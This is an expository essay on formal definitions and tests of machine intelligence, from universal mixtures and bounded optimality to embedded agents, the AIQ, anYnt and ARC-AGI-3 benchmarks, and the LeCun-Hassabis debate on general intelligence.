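A program can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity, but no program can learn them all. A practical way to cover a limited range is to mix a finite pool of predictors. In each round, a predictor's loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the bit that came up, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit. By Sterkenburg's guarantee, on any sequence, computable or not, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in the pool by at most $-\log_2 w$, where $w$ is that predictor's starting weight. With a million equally weighted predictors, the difference is at most about 20 bits, however long the sequence.

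The mixture also has a diagonal sequence, on which it loses at least one bit per round. By the same guarantee, each of the million predictors loses at least n − 20 bits over n rounds of that sequence. So the mixture fails badly only where every predictor in its pool fails. An agent has no comparable guarantee, because its choices can lead it into traps.

An agent with limited memory fails in simpler environments. Suppose a deterministic agent has ten bits of memory. Its memory has only 1,024 possible states, so in its diagonal environment some state must recur within 1,024 rounds. From then on, the sequence repeats a block of at most 1,024 bits. The agent gets every bit wrong, but an agent with enough memory to store the block could learn to predict the sequence perfectly.

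An agent that adds memory and considers longer programs as it runs still has a diagonal environment if a computable rule governs its growth, because the agent and the rule together are a single program. Information from outside, such as the number $h$ in Legg's construction, could extend what the agent can learn, but a predictor can't obtain this kind of information just by observing the sequence.

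These failures may rarely matter in practice. The diagonal environment for a long program has a tiny guaranteed weight, and few natural processes would contain a copy of the agent. But an opponent might have one. Someone with a copy of a deterministic chess program can search for a game that beats it, then win with the same moves every time.

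## Measures that count memory, time and place in the world

The universal intelligence score ignores how long an agent takes to act. The environment waits for each action, so an agent that takes a billion years per move scores the same as one that makes the same moves in a second. In a timed chess game, by contrast, a program that finds the winning move after its clock has run out still loses. The score also places the agent outside its environment, which can send it observations and rewards but can't read its memory, damage it or switch it off.

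### Do resource limits belong in the definition?

Many definitions of intelligence mention efficiency or limited resources. *Universal Intelligence* calls such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every agent has them and the definition needn't mention them. If they aren't, someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. The example of the rat with human abilities and a small brain supports a similar point about how people ordinarily use the word. Legg and Hutter call finding the most intelligence per unit of computation a key goal of AI research, but they treat efficiency as a separate quantity.

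The rat example is a good argument against dividing an agent's intelligence by the computation it uses. The claim that computational limits are superfluous is weaker. Physical limits determine which agents can exist, but they don't stop the formula from giving a high score to an agent whose answers would always come too late. AIXI*tl* could need 40 billion years for one action without lowering its score. We could try to fix this by letting the environment keep changing while the agent thinks. But then an agent's value would depend on the machine running it, and Legg and Hutter define an agent only as a rule that maps histories to actions.

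The computer scientist Pei Wang takes the opposite view. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as adaptation "with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system has roughly constant speed and memory, and new tasks can arrive at any moment, each with some time pressure. Tasks can have any content, so the system may receive information that contradicts its beliefs or face problems for which it has no method.

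Wang's definition of intelligence requires resources to be insufficient, which is a stronger condition than being limited. A pocket calculator has very little memory, but enough for every sum it accepts, so by this definition it has no intelligence. Wang contrasts intelligence with fixed ability, which we call instinct in animals and computation in machines. Instinct can work better than intelligence in a world that hardly changes, and neither works in a completely unpredictable one.

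Wang replied to the rat argument in the online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*. Although every theory leaves things out, Wang thinks this one leaves out a defining feature of intelligence. Giving a limited system more resources also doesn't necessarily make it more like an unlimited one. For example, no computable approximation of Solomonoff's predictor shares the predictor's long-run behaviour. Wang adds that intelligence tests always have some time limit, and that people don't usually consider checking every possibility an intelligent way to solve a problem.

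Wang says that Legg and Hutter's definition concerns a different problem, without calling it wrong. Under Wang's definition, there is no highest-scoring agent. A system under time pressure has to ignore some possibilities, and its future may not resemble its past, so no solution is guaranteed to be the best. There may not be a score either. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that we can sometimes compare two things but not measure them, because some pairs may not be comparable or there may be no natural unit.

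Wang's intelligent systems must accept a general range of problems, which can be far more than they can solve. Wang also counts a system as having adapted if it adjusts sensibly to its experience, even if the world then changes and the adjustment makes things worse. A reply to Wang, *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role. That seems right for comparing systems, because otherwise it's hard to say why one way of adapting is better than another.

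### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, had already included resource limits without rewarding low resource use for its own sake. They fix a machine $M$ and look for the program that performs best on it. The machine runs the program one time step at a time and outputs an action at each step. If the program is still computing, the action may be to do nothing while the environment keeps changing.

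Let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the set of programs that $M$ can run, and let $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ be the average performance of program $l$ over a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$, weighted by their probabilities. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the program

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

In tournament chess, a program that searches every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but might take $10^{50}$ times too long. If the computer has 8 megabytes of program memory, or about 67 million bits, there are only finitely many possible programs, so at least one of them has the best expected result. Russell and Subramanian do not identify which one.

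They do find the best programs for a simpler case, a machine that has to read the address on each letter and sort the letter before the next one arrives. Two decision procedures from their examples show how the answer depends on the machine. One takes 5 seconds and gives a result worth 0.5, and the other takes 7 seconds and gives one worth 0.7. The deadline comes at a random time within 10 seconds, and a result that misses it is worth nothing.

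| Procedure | Average value on the original machine | Average value on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds, worth 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 7 seconds, worth 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.455 |

The quicker procedure is better on the original machine and worse on the faster one. To make such results less sensitive to hardware, Russell and Subramanian define *asymptotic* bounded optimality. Under the worst-case version of this definition, a program qualifies if some fixed increase in its machine's speed or memory would let it match any other program in all sufficiently complex environments.

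They use this idea to handle unknown deadlines. Their program runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, until it receives a signal that time is up. On a machine four times as fast, their program does at least as well as one designed for the actual distribution of deadlines.

Some bounded program always reaches the maximum under this definition, because it only compares programs that the machine can run. Whether that program is general depends on the environments. If they only involve sorting mail, for example, the optimal program can be one that does nothing else.

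In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) generalize the definition by combining it with a universal prior. They look for the program that performs best on average across all computable environments while fitting in a given memory and using at most a given number of steps per action. This program must itself stay within those limits, unlike AIXI*tl*, whose own computation far exceeds the limits on its candidate programs.

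The definition isn't computable, but the program it selects is, so that program also fails in some environment. It seems fair to call the program general if the machine is large, since no other program within the same limits has a higher weighted average. On a tiny machine, the best program could be one that ignores what it observes. The result now depends on two machines, one that runs the agent and one that determines the weight of each environment.

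### Weighting by relevance and dividing by cost

Another approach is to change the weights and lower agents' scores for using more resources. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel does both in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). He defines *pragmatic general intelligence* as an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments, with separate weights for the goals and the environments. The weights can reflect what a certain kind of agent is likely to encounter, so a world of objects and faces can get a large weight even if the program that describes it is long.

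Goertzel wanted a measure closer to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which are universal to some extent but also specialised. Goertzel and Monroe argue in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* that, because resources are limited, any real general intelligence will combine general principles with structures that reflect the tasks and environments it developed in.

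A bounded agent can come close to the maximum if nearly all the weight is on a few manageable tasks, but it may be a specialist. Deep Blue, for example, would do extremely well if only chess counted. Goertzel therefore adds a separate measure of an agent's degree of generality, to distinguish general AI from narrow AI.

*Efficient pragmatic general intelligence* adjusts the same ability for the computing resources used. In the simplest version, we divide one by the other:

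| Agent | Ability | Computing cost | Ability per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful planner | 0.90 | 100 | 0.009 |
| Quick learner | 0.30 | 10 | 0.03 |
| Always takes the same action | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 |

The agent that never responds to anything scores highest by a wide margin, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does, and it collects this reward using almost no resources. A bounded agent can do very well on such a ratio, but the winner needn't be general or even adaptive. Legg and Hutter's rat is a fair objection to the ratio, but not to bounded optimality, which sets a limit on resources and gives no credit for using less.

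### An agent that the world runs

None of these measures lets the world interfere with the agent's workings. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, compares AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player affects the game only by pressing buttons, and nothing in the game can change the player's brain. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent may take serious risks if it doesn't recognise that something could alter its memory or hardware.

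The later version of the universal intelligence score accounts for death only as missing probability. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that this missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying.

Orseau and Ring remove the separation in two stages. They start with *space-embedded* agents, whose code and memory are part of the environment. At each time step, the agent proposes its next version, but the environment determines what that version is. A separate computer still runs the code. Such an agent could predict that its programmers will give it new sensors or better code, which AIXI can't do even in principle.

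It is also more exposed, because for any agent there is an environment that gives that agent no reward and every other agent full reward. Acting at random helped against the diagonal environments, but it doesn't help here because this environment recognises the agent by its code and doesn't have to predict its actions.

In the second step, the environment also runs the code. The agent becomes *space-time embedded*, and it can compute only as much as the world allows. Orseau and Ring define the best such agent as

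$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde{l}}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

The symbol $\pi_t$ no longer stands for a rule. It is the string of bits that makes up the agent's part of the world at step $t$. The strings before step $t$ are $\pi_{<t}$, and those up to and including it are $\pi_{1:t}$. Someone has to supply four things:

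- $\tilde{l}$, the maximum length of the starting string $\pi_1$, or how many bits the programmers are prepared to write;
- $\rho$, the odds of each possible next string given all the earlier ones, which describe how the world works or our best estimate of it;
- $u$, a utility between 0 and 1 for each sequence of strings;
- $\gamma_t$, the weight of each step, with all the weights adding up to 1.

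For each starting string, the formula adds up the expected utility over every way the world could develop. It then selects the string with the highest total. After the first step, the string can grow beyond $\tilde{l}$ bits if the world allows this.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules about their neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells. If the square is 10 by 10, there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible starting patterns. The square contains a small pattern called the agent's "heart", and the utility is 1 as long as the heart survives. Small travelling patterns called gliders can cross the grid and destroy the heart.

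A design whose heart has a 90% chance of surviving each step lasts about ten steps on average, and one with a 99% chance lasts about a hundred. To survive longer, the pattern may have to detect gliders and avoid them.

The formula has no separate actions, observations or rewards, and it doesn't mark where the agent ends. The heart could drift out of the original square, or the utility could depend on the whole grid. The goal doesn't have to appear inside the agent. The agent doesn't choose its actions in any special sense, because everything it does follows from the world's rules. Orseau and Ring say that only the programmers who write the starting string exercise genuine choice, and they are part of the world too. They think the framework at least makes it possible to discuss the questions this raises, such as what it means for an agent to die.

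Since there are finitely many starting strings, one of them reaches the maximum, and it needs no resources beyond those of its world. Finding that string requires insight into $\rho$, the universe we live in, and Orseau and Ring admit that we lack much of that insight.

Whether the winner is general depends on $\rho$ and $u$. Suppose the heart is a 2-by-2 block of live cells and nothing ever comes near it. Under the rules of the Game of Life, the block never changes, so it gets the maximum utility by itself, without doing anything. *Universal Intelligence* makes a similar point about animals: if survival or number of offspring measured success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the framework seems to capture all the problems of embedded agents, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

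### Agents that predict their own actions

Wyeth and Hutter make a smaller change to AIXI. Their *joint AIXI* assumes that the same rules produce its actions and its observations, so it predicts both as a single sequence and can learn from its own actions. Suppose it considers two universes equally likely, and the agent goes left nine times in ten in the first and one time in ten in the second. As soon as joint AIXI goes left, it raises the probability of the first universe to 90%. Ordinary AIXI treats its action as a free input and learns nothing until it sees the result.

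Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail. Wyeth and Hutter tested this assumption in one of the simplest possible environments, where the agent names 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI's mixture learns this rule whatever actions the agent takes. But for at least one sequence of actions, joint AIXI's mixture never becomes reliably certain that the reward will match the action, and the probability it gives to the whole series of correct rewards shrinks to zero.

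This is less damaging than it sounds, because no program can generate the harmful sequence and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose it. Joint AIXI's real actions come from a calculation too hard for any of its own hypotheses to reproduce, so Wyeth and Hutter assumed that an adversary picks the actions.

We can also partly repair the problem by rescaling the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol so that they always add up to 1. The mixture then learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments involving chance, but the question is open.

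*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, from November 2025, avoids the problem with a stronger assumption. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes, which include the agents themselves, and the true universe must be among those they consider, a condition known as a *grain of truth*. If this condition holds, their predictions converge to the true odds, even when the universe contains other agents that are learning about them in turn. Like reflective AIXI, these agents need a reflective oracle to meet the condition.

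The main result is that several such agents, when they interact, approach what the paper calls a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does nearly as well as it can according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs include how its own choices correlate with the choices of others.

This matters most when the agents are alike. Suppose two copies of an agent each decide whether to cooperate. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let $p$ be the probability that the other copy makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. The expected score is $3p$ for cooperating and $p + 5(1-p)$ for defecting, so cooperating is better when $p$ is above 5/7. If an agent is certain that its copy will make the same choice, it expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

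Under classical game theory, the agent should defect, because its choice doesn't cause the other copy's choice and defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other does. Embedded agents cooperate because they treat their own choice as evidence about the other's, an approach called *evidential decision theory*. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational. The paper argues that it is, and that a preference for short programs gives an agent reason to expect other agents to be similar to it. Describing two particular unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each takes about 2,000 bits, while describing one agent and an instruction to copy it takes little more than 1,000.

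These agents consider every computable universe, so they can reasonably be called general. But the equilibrium is only as good as their beliefs, and a mistaken belief about an action they never try can last forever. No bounded agent can be one of them, because they rely on a hypothetical oracle. They also include themselves in the world they predict, but their thinking uses none of that world's resources. They finish any calculation before the world takes its next step, whereas a glider might destroy the core of Orseau and Ring's agent while it was still working out where to move.

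The paper proposes its agents as a theoretical model of current AI agents built on large pretrained models, which also predict actions and observations as a single sequence. Current agents are bounded and have no oracle, so the convergence results apply to them only if the true universe, including the agent itself, is among the possibilities they can represent.

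## Attempts to turn the definition into a test

Nobody can compute the universal intelligence score exactly, but a tester can estimate something close to it. The tester draws random programs, lets the agent interact with each one as its environment, and averages the rewards. If the agent earns a total of $R_1$ in one trial with the first program, $R_2$ with the second, and so on, its estimated score after $N$ programs is

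$$\frac{R_1 + R_2 + \cdots + R_N}{N}.$$

The weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$ are missing because coin tosses generate the programs, which already makes short ones come up more often. An environment's share of the samples comes from every program that produces it, not only the shortest.

Sampling also avoids the problem that no program can compute $K$, because the tester never needs to know how complex an environment is. Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-test, which asks for the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j, selects its items by complexity, so its tester does have to find it. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running over 2 trillion programs.

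Other obstacles remain. Some random programs run forever without producing a reward, and many give the same reward whatever the agent does. The tester can't tell whether a program keeps its total reward below 1, as the 2007 definition requires. The agent also has to start each environment with an empty history, which is easy to arrange for software but not for a person.

### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

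Legg and Veness dealt with these obstacles in 2011 and called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Their reference machine runs BF, a tiny programming language with eight instructions. Two move a pointer along a row of memory cells, two raise or lower the number in the current cell, two mark the start and end of a loop, and two read and write symbols. Random strings of these instructions make valid programs, so BF is easy to sample. Legg and Veness added a ninth instruction, `%`, which puts a random symbol in the current cell, so that environments could involve chance.

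In each cycle, the program can read the agent's recent actions. The first symbol it writes is the reward and the next is the observation. For example, the program `,..` reads the latest action and writes it twice. The agent's reward is then the same symbol as its action, so it should always choose the highest symbol.

Legg and Veness discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 computation steps in a cycle. They ended a cycle as soon as the program tried to write more than it should, which stopped many endless loops. About 90% of programs then finished every cycle in time. They also deleted pointless code, such as a step right followed by a step left, and discarded programs that couldn't read the agent's actions or couldn't write anything.

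Some useless environments pass these filters. The program `,%..` reads the agent's action, replaces it with a random symbol and outputs that symbol as the reward, so no agent can do better than chance. Such environments waste time, but they don't favour any agent, because they add the same expected amount to every score.

Rewards range from −100 to 100 and trials have a fixed length, with no discounting. Because the machine reverses the rewards in half of all programs, an agent that acts at random scores 0 on average. Legg and Veness tested six agents:

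| Agent | How it chooses its actions |
|---|---|
| Random | Every action is equally likely |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Estimates the long-run reward of each action after each observation (a method called Q-learning) |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also credits earlier actions for a reward |
| HLQ(λ) | Does the same as Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
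| MC-AIXI | Uses the sampling approximation of AIXI that learned to play Pac-Man |

Each agent faced 10,000 sampled programs, except MC-AIXI, which needs much more computing time. If the score is the average reward per cycle, plain random sampling with 10,000 programs gives a standard error of at most $100/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$ point. Legg and Veness reduced the error further by running each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, and by sampling more heavily from the types of program whose results varied most.

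In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents' scores followed the order in the table, from Random at 0 up to MC-AIXI, as Legg and Veness had expected. This order also resembles the ranking of agents that the 2007 paper gave without proof.

In shorter trials, the learning agents scored lower because they had less time to learn. MC-AIXI fell in the ranking because its complex model learns slowly, but the other agents kept their order. The machine used 5 symbols, and Legg and Veness got similar results with 2, 10 and 20 symbols, with longer observations, and with the order of reward and observation reversed. More computing steps per cycle made no measurable difference. MC-AIXI always scored higher with more time to search. A longer memory for its model seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of 8, although the error bars were too wide to be sure.

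This is encouraging evidence that a simple machine chosen without any particular agent in mind gives a sensible ranking. But all of these were small changes to one language, and Legg and Veness describe BF as a single data point. They also searched for the settings that gave each learning agent its best score, so the scores are for agents tuned to this test.

### A test that adapts to the examinee

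Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argued in 2010 that drawing environments at random would make a poor test. On a machine with very short programs, the 16 or so environments with a complexity of at most 4 bits would have about 95% of the weight, so the tester would keep drawing the same trivial ones. Removing the repeats would leave little more than a list of environments in order of complexity, starting with the simplest. The problem is milder in BF, where slightly under 40% of Legg and Veness's programs had ten symbols or fewer. Programs with fewer than five symbols were dull, and many with 30 were incomprehensible to a human reader.

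Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that would work for any animal or machine, whatever its speed or level of ability. They also wanted an *anytime* test, which the tester could stop at any moment and still get a score. The longer the test ran, the more accurate the score would be. These goals required several changes to Legg and Hutter's formula.

The first change penalises slow environments, since nobody can run a test in which the next observation takes hours to arrive. An environment's complexity becomes

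$$Kt^{\max}(\mu) = \min_p \bigl[\, l(p) + \log t_{\max}(p) \,\bigr],$$

where $p$ is any program for the environment, $l(p)$ is its length and $t_{\max}(p)$ is its slowest response within a fixed number of steps. With logarithms to base 2, a program that takes up to 1,024 steps to respond counts as ten bits longer. Unlike $K$, this quantity is computable.

They also require that the agent can always affect its rewards. This excludes environments that give the same rewards whatever the agent does. It also excludes the two doors, because the agent's actions no longer affect its rewards once it has gone through one. An environment can still have a door that leads somewhere permanently worse, as long as the agent's actions still affect its rewards there. Draughts does not meet this requirement, because in some positions every move loses. A tester could fix this by giving more points for losing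 after 45 moves than after 25.

Finally, rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must average 0. In one example, there are three cells, each with a button. A white ball appears in one cell and a black ball in another. Pressing the white ball's button earns 1, the black ball's −1 and the empty cell's 0. For an ape, these rewards could be two bananas, none and one. Of the six possible arrangements, only the four without the black ball in the first cell occur, all equally often. The white ball is in the first cell in two of them.

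| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always presses the first button | 0.5 |
| Always presses the second, or always the third | −0.25 |
| Presses at random | 0 |
| Looks for the white ball and presses its button | 1 |

The examinee's score is its average reward per step across a finite sample of such environments. The tester must decide how long each one should last. Even a very intelligent agent may do no better than chance in a complex environment if the test stops before the agent has seen the pattern. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe considered correcting scores for complexity and time, but thought any particular correction would be "a source of permanent discussion". Their anytime test instead adjusts the complexity of the environments to the examinee's level during the test. As a result, complex environments count for more than in Legg and Hutter's score.

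### People against Q-learning

In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe a simplified version of this test built by the anYnt project. The examinee and two objects, called Good and Evil, move between cells. The examinee gets a positive reward for landing on Good's cell and a negative one for landing on Evil's. Good and Evil move by the same rule, so an examinee that moves at random averages 0. The connections between cells are random, because a map with directions such as left and up would favour people and many animals. The human version doesn't mark Evil with a skull or any other symbol that would reveal its role.

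The test has seven environments, each with 3 to 9 cells. The smallest lasts 20 steps and the largest 80, and all seven together take 350. At an estimated four seconds per step, a person needs about 23 minutes. The objects' movements repeat after about as many steps as there are cells, so the examinee sees each pattern seven to nine times.

The researchers first tested Q-learning alone. As expected, it earned less reward in environments that were harder according to the theory. They then gave people and Q-learning the same environments, and people did not show the expected advantage.

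Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest several reasons. The environments were small enough for Q-learning to keep a table of nearly everything that could happen. They had no noise, and the objects didn't react to the player. People also couldn't apply what they had learned in one exercise to the next. The researchers concluded that the test was going in the right direction but didn't capture some components of intelligence. Legg and Veness add that the patterns were simple and random, which suits algorithms better than people.

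The test may instead have measured what it was supposed to measure. Legg and Hutter had doubted that people would score very high compared with some learning algorithms. The anYnt researchers blamed the test because they were confident that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. Legg and Veness trusted AIQ partly because it ranked agents as they expected. Both judgements rely on a prior opinion about which agents are more intelligent, so neither experiment could easily have shown that the opinion was wrong.

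### Sampling games

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) proposes sampling from a language for describing games instead of an ordinary programming language, so that a larger share of the environments would be worth playing. The games favoured by random sampling would still depend heavily on the language chosen. The rules of tic-tac-toe, for example, take two pages in one existing game language but six lines in another, which was designed for board games.

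Schaul and colleagues also split each trial into two parts. In the first, the agent can practise without its rewards counting, so it can explore without lowering its score. When the agent chooses to move on, the game restarts, and its score is its average over the games it then completes. If the score measured improvement instead, an agent could cheat by playing badly at first. They expected many random games to be trivial or impossible, but thought the more interesting games would still determine the ranking.

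### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026, also uses unfamiliar games, but people design them. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), bases the test on Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The game waits for each move, so thinking time doesn't count.

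The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols, and relied on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They used program length to check that the games were different enough. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. Except in some introductory levels, they also aimed for a random player to succeed no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

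Ten people tried each game, and the test included only games that at least two of them finished the first time they saw it. Each game is therefore solvable by some people, but not necessarily by a typical person.

An agent that finishes a level in $a$ actions scores about $(h/a)^2$, up to a cap, where $h$ is the number of actions taken by a middling performer among the people who finished that level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so an agent that matches people on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores 40% overall.

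| | AIQ | anYnt prototype | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of environments | Random BF programs | Random maps and movement patterns | Human designers |
| Number of environments | 10,000 samples for most agents | 7 | 135, of which 110 are private |
| Basis of the score | Average reward | Average reward | Actions needed, compared with people |
| Human performance | Not tested | No clear lead over Q-learning | Far ahead of every AI model at launch |

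At launch, the best AI model scored 0.5%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the record was 7.8% by July. Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2%, according to the news site The Decoder, and ARC Prize attributed the gain to the model's better logical reasoning.

The later scores depend heavily on the software around the model. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. A *provider adapter* also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long records so that it can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both results for that model, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the most recent standard scores:

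| Model | Standard setup | With a provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

(The 97.7% for Fable comes from ARC Prize's results page and presumably involved an adapter, since the page's figures for Gemini and GPT-6.2 match their adapter scores.)

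OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the improvement to keeping the model's reasoning and condensing old material. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that it used one setup for every company's official scores to keep the comparison fair.

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, both scores can be right, because the same model with a better memory is a different agent. The adapter score is more relevant to what a system can do, while the standard score is more relevant to how well models cope with the same limited memory.

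Software written specifically for these games is a bigger problem. Such software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0% with or without the software. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games with software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for a system built on an open-source model, running offline on a single graphics card for nine hours. Frieder credits many separate design choices, so part of that score reflects the designer's knowledge of the test.

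The foundation has also released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves. The program is a small version of the lookup table discussed earlier, and it shows why a perfect score on known environments is no evidence of learning.

### What a perfect score shows

GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% is much better evidence because it comes from private games. That score required the agent to work out the rules and goals of 55 games and finish them about as efficiently as people do. The earlier GPT-6 Astra already needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that it wrote down the games' mechanics as compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning. This is close to the search for short descriptions that Legg and Hutter wanted to reward.

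Keeping the games private doesn't rule out special preparation. A company can generate millions of similar tasks and train a model on them. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for those puzzles in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention the code or the test. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 deliberately differ from the public ones, which makes such preparation less useful.

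Even without preparation, 55 games leave some uncertainty. An agent that failed 5% of all games of this kind would have about a 6% chance of solving all 55 if they were chosen at random. This calculation applies only to games from the same designers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), calls the result impressive but says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

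The test leaves out many environments. People must be able to finish a game in about 20 minutes, so it excludes tasks that take months to learn or that only a superhuman agent could solve. A mistake lowers the score but can't destroy the agent, so the score gives little information about whether the agent explores safely. Two agents that both reach 100% could differ greatly on harder problems. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

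The choice of environments also affects how people compare with machines. The anYnt researchers tried to remove the advantages people get from living in a familiar kind of space, and people did no better than Q-learning. ARC-AGI-3 includes only games that some people could solve using ordinary ideas about objects and space, and at launch people did far better than models much more capable than Q-learning. Neither set of environments is neutral. Choosing games by hand gives some environments more weight than others, as choosing a reference machine does, but nobody can write down the weights that result.

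## The dispute over whether general intelligence exists

The AGI in ARC-AGI-3 stands for artificial general intelligence. In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides. "Universal intelligence" is Legg and Hutter's term, and Legg co-founded DeepMind.

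### LeCun's case

LeCun had raised his objection before the podcast. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a talk in Paris in which he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is quite specialised. On the podcast he said that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, and that humans seem general only to themselves.

His main example is chess. Computers play far better than people because a person doesn't have enough memory to explore a large tree of moves and replies. Yet robots still can't do what any cat can. This pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, makes sense if evolution prepared people to move around in the physical world and not to search through chess moves.

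LeCun has also made an argument based on eyesight. Cells in the brain's visual cortex connect mostly to nearby cells, which suits a world where neighbouring points usually belong to the same object. If a pair of glasses rearranged the points of every image in some fixed way, the images would still contain the same information, but LeCun thinks the wearer could never relearn to see. A learning program with no built-in assumption about which points are neighbours would do equally well with the original or rearranged images.

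We can also count the tasks that people can't learn. A 6-by-6 grid of black and white cells can show $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion, different pictures. Suppose a person has to learn a rule that sorts these pictures into two groups. Almost every such rule has no pattern, so they would have to memorise which group each picture belongs to. At one picture per second, this would take nearly 2,200 years.

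No person could memorize the answers, but they would fit in 8.6 gigabytes, which a cheap memory stick could hold. A 10-by-10 grid, however, has about $10^{30}$ pictures, and no existing machine could store the answers for those. The count therefore shows that every finite learner covers a tiny share of all possible tasks, but it is weaker evidence that people in particular are narrow. Chess is better evidence of that, since machines can play it well and people can't.

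### Hassabis's case

Hassabis agreed that, because of the no free lunch theorem, any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But his claim was about the system's architecture, its basic design before it learns anything. He wrote that a general architecture can, "in the Turing Machine sense", learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He called brains and AI foundation models, the large models that companies train on broad data, "approximate Turing Machines".

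He also drew the opposite lesson from chess. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human player, doesn't play perfectly, because he has finite memory and limited time for each move. But people invented chess, as well as science and the 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

This is Hassabis's strongest argument, because it concerns what brains have done and doesn't rely on unlimited memory. If brains could handle only the tasks they evolved for, it would be hard to explain how people got so far beyond them. But the argument proves less than it seems to. People designed chess for people to play, so it isn't a random sample of possible games. Building a 747 required many specialists and generations of written knowledge, so it is better evidence of what humanity can do than of what a single brain can do.

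### A proposed replacement for AGI

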